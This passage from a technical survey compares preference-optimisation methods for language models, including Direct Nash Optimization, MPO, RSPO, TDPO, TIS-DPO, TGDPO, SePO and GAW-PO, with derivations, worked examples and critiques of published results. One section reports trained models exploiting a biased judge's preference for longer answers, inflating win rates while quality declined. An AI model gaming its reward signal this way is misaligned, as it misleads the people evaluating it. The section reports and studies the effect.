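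In practice, Rosset and colleagues replace this loss with the DPO loss. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target probability cannot exceed σ(1), or 0.73. Scaling up the win rates and β by the same factor leaves the ideal update unchanged and brings the target closer to 1, where the loss becomes ordinary DPO. They keep only pairs whose quality differs by a wide margin so that β does not have to become too large. A language model scores the sampled answers together with one from a stronger teacher model, whose answer can be either the chosen or the rejected one. With GPT-4-Turbo as both teacher and judge, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after six rounds.

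### The 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented this practical version from its published description and ran it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They ran the experiments in 2024, so the models are old.

Each of three rounds used a third of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. An answer with at least 5 points counted as chosen, and any answer at least 2 points lower counted as rejected. If the trained model's answer beat GPT-4o's, a gap of 1 point was enough, because GPT-4o tends to favour its own writing. Each round also reused up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, and smaller shares from earlier rounds. Training used the DPO loss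 with β = 0.1.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, and average answer lengths in characters. These win rates cannot be compared with SPPO's because the judge and the opponent differ from the standard ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% (2,237) | 6.8% (1,375) |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% (2,173) | 7.1% (1,465) |
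| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% (3,281) | 9.9% (2,424) |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% (3,626) | 13.6% (5,365) |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% (3,786) | 18.4% (7,506) |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% (1,873) | 23.1% (1,464) |

The larger models are Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The tuned Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times its size, but GPT-4o filled every role, so this is weak evidence about which model is better. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the teacher scoring the answers, the smaller Llama kept 62% of its improvement. With Mistral Large as the scorer, the Mistral model kept 82%.

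Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure on the Llama model, in a separate set of runs:

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

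The rule that GPT-4o's answer always wins resembles SPIN, but uses a teacher's answers instead of those in the dataset. It ignores cases where the model's answer is better than the teacher's, which became common as training went on. In the first round, GPT-4o scored the Llama model's answers 1.58 points below its own on average, but by the third it scored them 0.26 points above.

The last row is not a direct comparison, because that run began from an SFT model. Removing the older pairs lowered the score by 9.9 points relative to a run with the same start. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on new pairs may return to behaviours that earlier rounds had corrected.

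Almost all these differences disappear in the raw win rates, so the full procedure's advantage depends on the length correction, which nobody has checked for answers this long. Without GPT-4o's answers, the method scored the same as DPO on fixed data (37.0%), which suggests that much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. This evidence is inconclusive because the two runs used different data and amounts of training.

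Other choices had little effect. Sampling 1, 3, 5 or 7 answers per prompt gave win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. Raising the required score gap from 1 to 5 points cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The effect would probably have been larger if the DPO loss needed a wide gap to be a good approximation.

Every result comes from a single training run. Tsai and colleagues also did not test whether the method handles cyclic preferences, even though handling them is the reason for using a game.

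### Making the last model converge

Storing every past model to sample from their average would take a lot of space. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to make the latest model converge. Its update has two KL penalties. One keeps the new model close to the previous one, and the other pulls it towards a reference model that stays fixed for many steps.

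The second penalty stops the circling. With a fixed reference, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest model shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. But this is the equilibrium of a game that includes the penalty, so it is biased towards the reference. MPO removes the bias by periodically replacing the reference with the current model and starting again. Wang and colleagues prove that the endpoints of these rounds converge to the equilibrium of the original game.

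In practice they replace the reference once per round and train with reinforcement learning, using the judge's preference as the reward. In a safety test with Gemma-2B, a separate model scored harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. The score fell from 6.4 for the SFT model to −11.4 after three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2, and keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results. General ability barely changed, with four rounds on Llama-3-8B raising the average of six harder tests from 33.2 to 34.0.

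Regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO) deliberately keeps the bias. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) add a penalty λR(π, μ) to the SPPO loss, where μ is the model before self-play and R measures how far π is from μ. They prove that the last model converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the penalty satisfies a convexity condition. R can be the KL divergence used in RLHF, the same divergence with its arguments swapped, or a chi-squared divergence, but the swapped KL divergence alone does not satisfy the condition.

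With PairRM as the judge, RSPO raised SPPO's third-round AlpacaEval score from 28.5% to 35.4% on Mistral-7B, from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% on Gemma-2-2B. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model, which favours RSPO. The penalty's large effect is also hard to explain if they kept SPPO's β of 0.001. For an answer with a win rate of 0.7, the SPPO term then pushes with a strength of about 400, while their KL penalty with λ = 0.5 pushes back with a strength of 10 once the log-ratio to μ reaches 10.

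### A biased judge over repeated rounds

Random errors by the judge do limited harm because they partly cancel over many comparisons, but a bias repeats in every round. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The longer answer's win rate is then 0.1 higher, whatever the model's current mix of the two, so each exact update adds 0.1/β to its log-odds. At β = 0.1, its share rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% in three rounds, and continues towards 100%. Sampling fresh answers doesn't help, because the judge also favours the longer ones among them.

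The equilibrium does not protect against this either, because it is based on the judge's preferences rather than people's. A lasting penalty for moving away from the original model does limit the damage. If the penalty is τ times the KL divergence from an original model that gives each of two answers half the time, the log-odds settle at 0.1/τ.

Real answers can also become longer than any the starting model wrote, so there is always a longer answer to favour. Tang and colleagues reran SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while the average answer grew from 1,802 characters after the first round to 3,402. The raw win rate stayed near 30% until the sixth round, which hid the decline because the benchmark's judge also favours long answers. RSPO did not stop the growth in length. On Llama-3-8B, its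 answers averaged 2,504 characters after three rounds, compared with 2,066 for SPPO.

PairRM preferred IPO's third-round model to SPPO's, although GPT-4-Turbo scored IPO's 8 points lower on AlpacaEval. IPO's answers were about 600 characters longer, and Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited the same bias in PairRM towards longer answers.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, analyse the related problem of sampling answers from a fixed model and choosing among them with an imperfect judge. They bound the distance from the true equilibrium by a constant times the product of the judge's error and a coverage term, which grows when the fixed model may rarely write the good answers. They also construct cases where no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The judge's error is averaged over the fixed model's own answers. Self-play moves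 away from those answers, so a judge that was accurate in the first round may be much less accurate by the fifth.

Using one model as both judge and evaluator makes a bias harder to detect. In the 2026 study GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training data, served as the opponent and judged the final test. Tsai and colleagues cite a measure of how far judges favour models trained on related data. It averaged about 24% when the judge had generated the data and 3–9% when the judge only shared a model family with the generator. They recommend a judge from outside the GPT family. That would expose a preference for GPT-4o's style, but it might miss a preference for length, which many judges share.

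## TDPO: limiting drift from the reference model at each token

The losses so far score an answer by its log-ratio, a single number for the whole text. But a model generates text one token at a time, and large changes in its token probabilities may not show up in that number. Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO) adds a measure of these changes to the DPO loss.

### The credit DPO gives each token

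An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and the state s_t is the prompt plus all earlier tokens. Each term multiplied by β is the implied reward of one token. DPO therefore already divides an answer's reward among its tokens, although the label covers only the whole answer.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain what this division means. They treat writing as a series of decisions, each of which may earn its own reward r(s, z) for choosing token z in state s. The judge compares the two answers' total rewards under the Bradley–Terry model. Let V(s) be the future reward, minus KL penalties, that the best model can expect from state s onwards. For that model,

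β log(π(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)) = r(s, z) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state after z. A token's implied reward is its own reward plus the change it makes to the model's prospects. Adding these up along an answer cancels every V except the first, V(x), which is the same for both answers and so drops out of the margin. What remains is exactly the DPO loss.

Suppose a mathematics solution earns a reward only if its final result is right. If the mistake is in the ninth step, V falls there, so the ideal model's negative credit belongs to that step. Since DPO pushes down every token of a rejected answer equally, the negative credit can concentrate on the mistake only if the correct steps also appear in chosen answers to the same or similar prompts.

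Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. In a correct summary of one post, they changed a job offer of 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The implied rewards changed mainly at the two false statements. This is a hand-made example, and they call for a larger study.

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked tokens by the log-ratios of a small DPO-trained model, then trained larger models on only the top-ranked tokens. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on half the tokens gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and using a larger share gave about the same result. When the small model had trained on less than half the data, the larger model ended up worse than before training, so the quality of the ranking mattered.

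### Forward and reverse KL

DPO uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the two answers. At each position, the model also assigns a probability to every other token, and these probabilities can change without affecting the log-ratio.

The KL divergence measures the change in the whole distribution, but it depends on which model supplies the average. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the tokens the trained model chooses, and it is the penalty in the RLHF objective. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the tokens the reference model chooses. Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

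| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Model 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Reverse KL from the reference is about the same for both models. Forward KL is five times as high for model 1 as for model 2, because model 1 has almost stopped using a token that the reference chose half the time. Model 2 still uses every token the reference uses and has only added one. Forward KL therefore penalises lost variety more heavily, while reverse KL is more sensitive to choices the reference would rarely make.

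DPO can miss Model 2's drift from the reference model. If the next token in an answer is A, that token's log-ratio is 0, even though about a quarter of the probability has moved from B to C.

### A penalty at every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an objective for each position separately. Let V_ref(s) be the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest of the answer from state s, and Q_ref(s, z) the expected reward if the next token is z and the reference model continues from there. The difference between them, called the advantage, is how much better z is than the reference model's average choice. At every state in the data, the new model should maximise

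E[Q_ref(s, z) − V_ref(s)] − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

with z sampled from π. This is the RLHF objective for a single token, so the solution has the familiar form:

π(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · e^(Q_ref(s, z)/β) / Z(s)

Solving for Q_ref gives β log(π(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)) + β log Z(s). Unlike Z(x) in DPO, Z(s) does not cancel between the two answers, because it depends on the tokens already written. Zeng and colleagues remove it within each answer instead. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref over the reference model's choices, so it contains the same β log Z(s), and subtracting it leaves

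Q_ref(s, z) − V_ref(s) = β log(π(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)) + β · KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

The last term appears because the log-ratio, averaged over tokens sampled from the reference model, equals the negative of the forward KL. The objective itself contains only reverse KL, and the forward KL comes from the value function.

Adding up the advantages along an answer gives its total reward minus V_ref(x), which again cancels between the two answers. Let D(y) be the forward KL summed over all positions in answer y. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is then σ(m − δ), with

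δ = β [D(y_l) − D(y_w)]

*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) expresses this as ordinary DPO with a different reference, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by e^(−D(y)) and rescaled. This reference changes as the model trains.

The derivation also leads to a different ideal model from DPO's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model can choose between two tokens. After the first, a tenth of its continuations get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. After the second, every continuation gets 0.5. Before rescaling, TDPO's target multiplies the first token's probability by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, and the second's by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. DPO's target multiplies them by about 2,200 and 148. DPO's target favours the first token because the trained model will have learned to continue it well, whereas TDPO's target depends on the average reward of the reference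 model's continuations. This difference could matter in reasoning, where the better route may be one that the reference model usually fails to finish.

### The two versions of the loss

The first version, TDPO₁, follows directly from the formula:

**L_TDPO₁ = −log σ(m − δ)**

If the model has drifted further along the rejected answer than along the chosen one, δ is positive, so the effective margin is smaller than m and the pair keeps more influence on training. The gradient also lowers D(y_l), which pulls the model back towards its reference along the rejected answer. But it raises D(y_w), because more drift along the chosen answer also reduces the loss.

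Zeng and colleagues did not want this second effect, so TDPO₂ changes the loss to

**L_TDPO₂ = −log σ(m − αβ [D(y_l) − sg(D(y_w))])**

The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the value of D(y_w) in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so training has no direct incentive to raise or lower it. The coefficient α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives standard DPO. Zeng and colleagues found that values from 1 to 5 controlled the KL divergence more tightly but made the reward harder to improve, and they used 0.5 in their remaining experiments.

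In outcome A of the worked pair, suppose D is 3 along the chosen answer and 13 along the rejected one. With β = 0.1, δ is 1, and the margin of 2 shrinks as follows:

| | Effective margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| TDPO₁ | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| TDPO₂, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |

The correction slows drift but does not cap it. Once a rejected token has become rare, lowering its log-probability by another unit adds β to m and increases the penalty by roughly αβ times the token's probability under the reference model. At α = 0.5, the penalty cancels 45% of the gain if that probability is 90% and 0.5% if it is 1%. The correction therefore mainly protects tokens that were likely under the reference model, and lowering the rejected answer's probability always reduces the loss.

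### What "token-level" covers

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that TDPO still relies on a Bradley–Terry model of whole answers. They argue that it only redistributes one answer-level signal across token positions, so the loss does not directly require the best choice at each token.

TDPO learns from comparisons of complete answers, so it has no more information than DPO about which tokens decided the result. It could still find the best choice at each token if the comparisons covered enough answers to determine every answer's reward. Those rewards would also determine Q_ref at every state, and the minimum of TDPO₁ would be the token-level optimum. But real datasets usually have one pair per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that the chosen answer's token beats the rejected answer's token at each position, which no annotator has confirmed.

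TDPO is called "token-level" because it measures and penalises drift at each token. The term does not refer to the feedback or mean that the loss identifies important tokens. TDPO keeps DPO's equal downward push on every token of a rejected answer. The KL term offsets part of that push according to the reference model's confidence, whether or not the token belongs to a mistake. *TD-DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate method for dialogue about autism interventions, accordingly lists TDPO apart from methods that weight tokens unequally or train on only a few of them.

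### The 2024 experiments

Zeng and colleagues first repeated the film-review task with GPT-2-large and β = 0.1. Under DPO, the summed KL divergence grew much faster along rejected answers than along chosen ones. TDPO₂ kept the two divergences closer together, and TDPO₁ had a weaker effect, as expected from its gradient. Both versions reached higher rewards than DPO at the same divergence from the reference model, and TDPO₂ did best.

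The second test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Diversity was measured by sampling 25 answers per prompt and computing the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. The test also included a version of DPO that replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward one.

| | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4 | 3.20 |
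| DPO with forward KL | 54.7 | 4.71 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1 | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3 | 4.92 |

Changing only the penalty raised diversity but lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, while TDPO₁ raised diversity as much with no loss of accuracy. The comparison leaves out the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety TDPO preserved. High entropy alone isn't a benefit, since a model that had learned nothing would have it too.

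TDPO₂'s 8-point accuracy gain is probably too large. Standard DPO reached 63.6% in the Dr. DPO experiments, which used the same model size, dataset and β. That is about 4 points above the baseline here and would halve TDPO₂'s lead.

GPT-4 then compared MT-Bench answers from the models trained on the helpful-harmless data. TDPO₂ had a higher win rate than the SFT model, PPO, DPO and TDPO₁. The PPO model used a public reward model, so this result is weak evidence of how well PPO can perform.

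### Later comparisons with DPO

Other groups have found a smaller advantage or none. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes TDPO's performance as "very close to that of DPO". Across five set-ups, TDPO scored between 3.8 points below DPO and 1.5 points above it.

Nguyen and colleagues used TDPO and DPO to train models from the same SFT models on versions of UltraFeedback, then ran six standard tests. With Llama-3-8B, TDPO averaged 67.9 and DPO 66.2. With Mistral-7B, DPO averaged 59.3 and TDPO 58.4, mainly because TDPO scored 28.7 on GSM8K and DPO scored 34.9. The standard error on GSM8K was about 1.2 points, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

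They also compared the Llama models' answers to 200 helpful-harmless prompts with the dataset's chosen answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TDPO won 90.5% of comparisons, DPO 87.5% and the SFT model 86.5%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the SFT model won 91.5%, TDPO 90.3% and DPO 86.2%. With so few prompts, TDPO's lead over DPO is only slightly larger than the sampling error.

TDPO's diversity advantage did not clearly carry over either. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that DPO and TDPO both had lower entropy than the SFT model, and that each model's answers overlapped more with one another than the SFT model's did. They were proposing a competing method, but had no obvious reason to favour DPO over TDPO.

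TDPO also took longer to train than DPO, at 2 hours 29 minutes compared with 1 hour 52 minutes on the same four GPUs. DPO needs only one stored number per answer from the reference model, whereas TDPO needs the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. That is usually too much to store, so the reference model has to stay in memory throughout training.

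## TIS-DPO and its successors: giving some tokens more weight

Several methods multiply each token's log-ratio by its own weight before summing. They are based on the claim that only some tokens make an answer better or worse, so equal weights dilute the training signal. To look for this pattern, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 assign a reward to every token in a sample of instruction-following data. About 36% of the tokens in the chosen answers held 80% of the total reward, so the reward was concentrated, though not in just a few words.

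### One decisive token

Suppose the prompt is "When did people first reach the Moon?", the chosen answer is "They landed in 1969" and the rejected answer is "They landed in 1968". If each word is one token, the first three tokens have the same context in both answers, so their log-ratios are equal and cancel in the margin. DPO then trains only on the year, and weighting the tokens would not help.

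Equal weights become a problem when the two answers are worded differently. If the rejected answer is "Astronauts got there in 1968", none of its words cancel with those in the chosen answer, and DPO pushes down all five although only the last is wrong. The table shows two ways this answer can lose 5 points of log-probability, with β = 0.1 and the chosen answer unchanged. The weighted version gives "1968" a weight of 3 and the other words 0.5 each.

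| | Every word loses 1 | "1968" loses 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss, equal weights | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Margin, weighted | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss, weighted | 0.474 | 0.201 |

DPO's loss is the same for both outcomes, but the weighted loss is lower when the whole drop falls on the wrong year. Each token's share of the gradient is also proportional to its weight, so the year receives 60% of the gradient instead of 20%. The correct words still become less likely, but more slowly.

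### How TIS-DPO sets the weights

The best-known method of this kind is token-level importance sampling DPO, which Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, derive from an imaginary dataset where equal weights would be right. At every position in that dataset, the next token has the same expected reward, and this reward is higher in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Of all such datasets, the one closest to the real data divides each token's real probability by

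w = k · e^(μr)

where r is the token's reward and k and μ are constants. Importance sampling, a standard way of estimating averages over one distribution from samples of another, then divides each token's reward term in the training objective by w. This has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty β by w for that token. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, therefore gives a log-ratio multiplied by wβ.

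TIS-DPO's derivation partly conflicts with its claim about important tokens. In the ideal model, a token's log-ratio is its reward divided by wβ, so a higher weight means a smaller change for the same reward. But whole-answer labels rarely determine the reward of a single token, and in practice the gradient determines which tokens change. A higher weight makes that gradient larger, which supports TIS-DPO more than the theorem does.

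Since nobody knows the token rewards, Liu and colleagues estimate them with two extra models. They train π⁺ with DPO on the preference pairs, and π⁻ with DPO on the same pairs with the answers swapped. The weight of token y_t after the text s_t is

w_t = exp(μ · clamp(log(π⁺(y_t|s_t) / π⁻(y_t|s_t)), −0.5, 1.5))

The clamp replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit, so that a few extreme ratios cannot dominate training. For chosen answers μ is 1, and for rejected answers it is −1. Writing ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t, the loss is

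**L_TIS-DPO = −log σ(β Σ_t w_t ℓ_t(y_w) − β Σ_t w_t ℓ_t(y_l) − η)**

where η is a weighted KL term adapted from TDPO. Leaving η out made little difference in their tests.

The limits keep the weights between 0.61 and 4.48 in a chosen answer and between 0.22 and 1.65 in a rejected one. If π⁺ made "1969" in the chosen answer twenty times as likely as π⁻ did, its weight would be 4.48. If π⁺ made "1968" in the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely as π⁻ did, its weight would be 1.65. TIS-DPO thus mostly gives more weight to the good tokens of chosen answers and reduces the penalty on the good tokens of rejected ones.

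### What the two models measure

The estimate assumes that a preference between whole answers implies a reward for each token. The ratio π⁺/π⁻ is high for any token more typical of chosen answers than rejected ones, whatever the reason. If the safer answers in a dataset usually open with an apology, the words of the apology get large weights, even if annotators cared only about what followed.

Liu and colleagues found one such bias themselves. In long answers, both chosen and rejected, the average weight rises with the token's position. Shrinking the weights by 0.5% per position improved the results slightly.

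Because of the two extra models, TIS-DPO also needs three training runs instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried two alternatives. One replaces the DPO models with a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers and another fine-tuned on the rejected ones, which still takes three runs. The other uses the original model for both, instructing it once to be a harmless assistant and once to be a harmful one, and needs no extra training.

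### Results for TIS-DPO

The main test measured how many of each model's answers to harmful requests were safe, as judged by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with those of the DPO model. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, followed by results for Llama-2-7B trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. KTO is a DPO variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

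| | Safe answers (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 / 56.7 | – |
| TDPO | 75.9 / 55.9 | 52.4 / 51.1 |
| KTO | 79.8 / 57.2 | 58.3 / 52.8 |
| PPO | 78.7 / 71.2 | 53.2 / 55.2 |
| TIS-DPO, two instructions | 75.9 / 55.9 | 49.4 / 52.4 |
| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 89.6 / 81.4 | 66.7 / 69.4 |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7 / 92.6 | 79.3 / 83.8 |

TIS-DPO did not reduce helpfulness on ordinary instructions, so its safety gain does not come from refusing every request, which would earn a perfect safety score. The extra computation does not explain the gain either, because DPO trained for three times as long reached only 79.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF. With 20% of the labels flipped, safety fell by 3.5 points for TIS-DPO and 9.2 points for DPO.

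Other details give less confidence. The version with two instructions has exactly the same safety, harmfulness, helpfulness and MT-Bench scores as TDPO on both datasets, which looks like a copying error. Liu and colleagues also tested random weights, which they describe as random numbers between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. The share of safe answers fell to 21%, and they concluded that their estimates matter. But taken literally, their description means that a quarter of the tokens had negative weights and were trained in the wrong direction, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of random weights that are all positive.

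The gains are much smaller outside safety. Across the six tests in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, TIS-DPO averaged only 0.4 points more than DPO with Mistral-7B and 0.6 points more with Llama-3-8B. Its answers were the least varied of any method compared. Safety may suit the method unusually well, because the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses.

### Weights from one DPO model

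*TGDPO* (token-level reward guidance) needs only one extra model, trained with ordinary DPO. That model gives each token an implied reward r̂ = β log(π_DPO/π_ref), and the token's weight is 1 + αr̂ in a chosen answer and 1 − αr̂ in a rejected one. A token in a chosen answer with a negative r̂ gets a weight below 1. Training still raises this token's probability as long as the weight is positive, although the paper suggests that training lowers it.

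TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 in four set-ups, and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its win rate on MT-Bench was lower than DPO's in one of the four.

The published weights seem too weak to produce these gains. The run with Llama-3-8B and PairRM as the judge used β = 0.01 in the formula for r̂ and α = 0.5. A token in a rejected answer that DPO had made 100 times less likely would have a weight of 1.02. With weights this close to 1, TGDPO should behave almost exactly like DPO. Yet at β = 0.1 in the main loss, TGDPO won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO won 34.8%. DPO's win rate rose to 41.7% at β = 0.01. Either the code scales r̂ differently from the formula or something other than the weights caused the gains.

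The derivation also has a gap. It drops a term that depends on the pair but not on the model, on the grounds that σ is increasing and a constant cannot change which model is best. That holds for one pair, but the constant differs between pairs in a dataset, and these differences change how strongly each pair influences the model.

SePO, by Yang and colleagues, trains only on tokens picked by a small DPO-trained model, which in effect gives each token a weight of 0 or 1. In their main tests, the loss keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen answer and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. The loss also drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the selected tokens, which makes it similar to SimPO, a DPO variant that compares average log-probability per token.

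That second change probably matters more than the selection. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.8% for DPO, 13.6% for SimPO and 14.4% for SePO, so SimPO achieved most of the gain while training on every token. SePO was weaker in mathematics and coding, where it led the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

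In their tests with TinyLlama, raising the share of rejected tokens from 10% to 90% while holding the share of chosen tokens fixed lowered the win rate in four of five cases. This suggests that equal weights may do more harm by pushing down the good parts of rejected answers than by raising the neutral parts of chosen ones.

### GAW-PO: comparing gradients

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It reweights only the tokens in the rejected answer, based on whether lowering a token's probability would interfere with learning the chosen answer.

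Every token has a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. If a rejected token's gradient points the same way as the chosen answer's gradient, pushing the token down partly undoes what the chosen answer teaches. GAW-PO measures the overlap with a dot product, once against the chosen answer in the same pair and once against the average over all chosen answers. The larger value is the token's score s_t, and its weight is

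w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|)

where the maximum runs over all tokens of the same answer. Computing these gradients over 7 billion parameters would cost too much, so Dutulescu and colleagues use a smaller set of added parameters that approximates them. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, though later runs on the same data can reuse them.

The fraction inside σ lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO roughly halves the total weight on rejected answers as well as redistributing it among their tokens. The halving alone changes how outcomes compare under the loss. In the first section's worked pair, outcomes A and B both have a margin of 2 under DPO. If every rejected token has a weight of 0.5, the margin becomes 1.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the loss is lower for A, where the chosen answer keeps its probability.

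### The comparison on OLMo 3

Dutulescu and colleagues compared GAW-PO with seven other methods on OLMo 3 7B, a model with public weights and training data. All runs started from the same SFT model and used the same 209,000 preference pairs, about 80% of the data in the original OLMo 3 recipe. They trained with each method for one pass through the data, using three random seeds. TI-DPO, one of the seven, weights tokens by the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on each token.

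The table gives the average over 11 tests and the results for four of them, with standard deviations over the seeds. MATH has competition problems, BBH has reasoning puzzles, LiveCodeBench has programming problems and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| | Average | MATH | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 39.86 | 67.7 ± 0.3 | 44.4 ± 0.8 | 20.3 ± 0.3 | 31.5 ± 1.7 |
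| DPO | 41.02 | 68.7 ± 0.4 | 45.5 ± 0.6 | 21.4 ± 0.3 | 33.3 ± 1.4 |
| IPO | 40.66 | 68.1 ± 0.7 | 45.4 ± 0.9 | 20.7 ± 0.1 | 32.0 ± 2.7 |
| KTO | 40.29 | 67.8 ± 0.5 | 45.1 ± 0.1 | 20.7 ± 0.1 | 31.9 ± 1.6 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 45.5 ± 0.6 | 21.1 ± 0.1 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 69.4 ± 0.4 | 45.3 ± 0.1 | 21.9 ± 0.3 | 34.1 ± 2.4 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 69.3 ± 0.5 | 45.1 ± 0.8 | 21.2 ± 0.2 | 31.6 ± 2.4 |
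| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 70.4 ± 0.2 | 49.8 ± 0.2 | 24.8 ± 0.4 | 29.8 ± 0.3 |

TIS-DPO leads DPO by 0.3 points on average across the 11 tests. If chance variation is independent from test to test, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so the lead may be due to chance. The run also used a modified TIS-DPO, with rescaled weights and the TDPO₂ form of the KL term.

GAW-PO's lead of 1.0 point over DPO is too large to be explained by variation between seeds. Almost three quarters of it comes from BBH and LiveCodeBench. But Dutulescu and colleagues were testing their own method, and they gave it a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. When they ran both methods at the higher rate and varied β, the two performed similarly at the larger values of β. Much of the lead in the table, where β was 0.1, may therefore come from the learning rate.

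The methods differ most at small values of β. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving and averaged 47.8 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any setting. GAW-PO gained almost 6 points over its own result at β = 0.1, which is more than any gap between methods in the table, so a ranking at one fixed β is a poor guide to what each loss can achieve.

Dutulescu and colleagues then tested whether the choice of tokens mattered at β = 0.002. A uniform weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the average of GAW-PO's weights, scored 45.7, and random weights between 0 and 1 scored 44.5. Most of the protection against collapse thus comes from weakening the push on rejected answers, which doesn't require choosing tokens by gradient. Choosing them by gradient scored 2.1 points higher than the uniform weight, and more than half of that gain came from one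 coding test, HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.4 to 75.4.

### TokenRatio: a preference at every position

The weighted losses still compare one total per answer. Nguyen and colleagues instead model a preference at each position, although the training labels still cover only whole answers. In their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), the chance that the chosen answer's token at position t beats the rejected answer's token is

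σ(S(s_w, y_w,t) − S(s_l, y_l,t))

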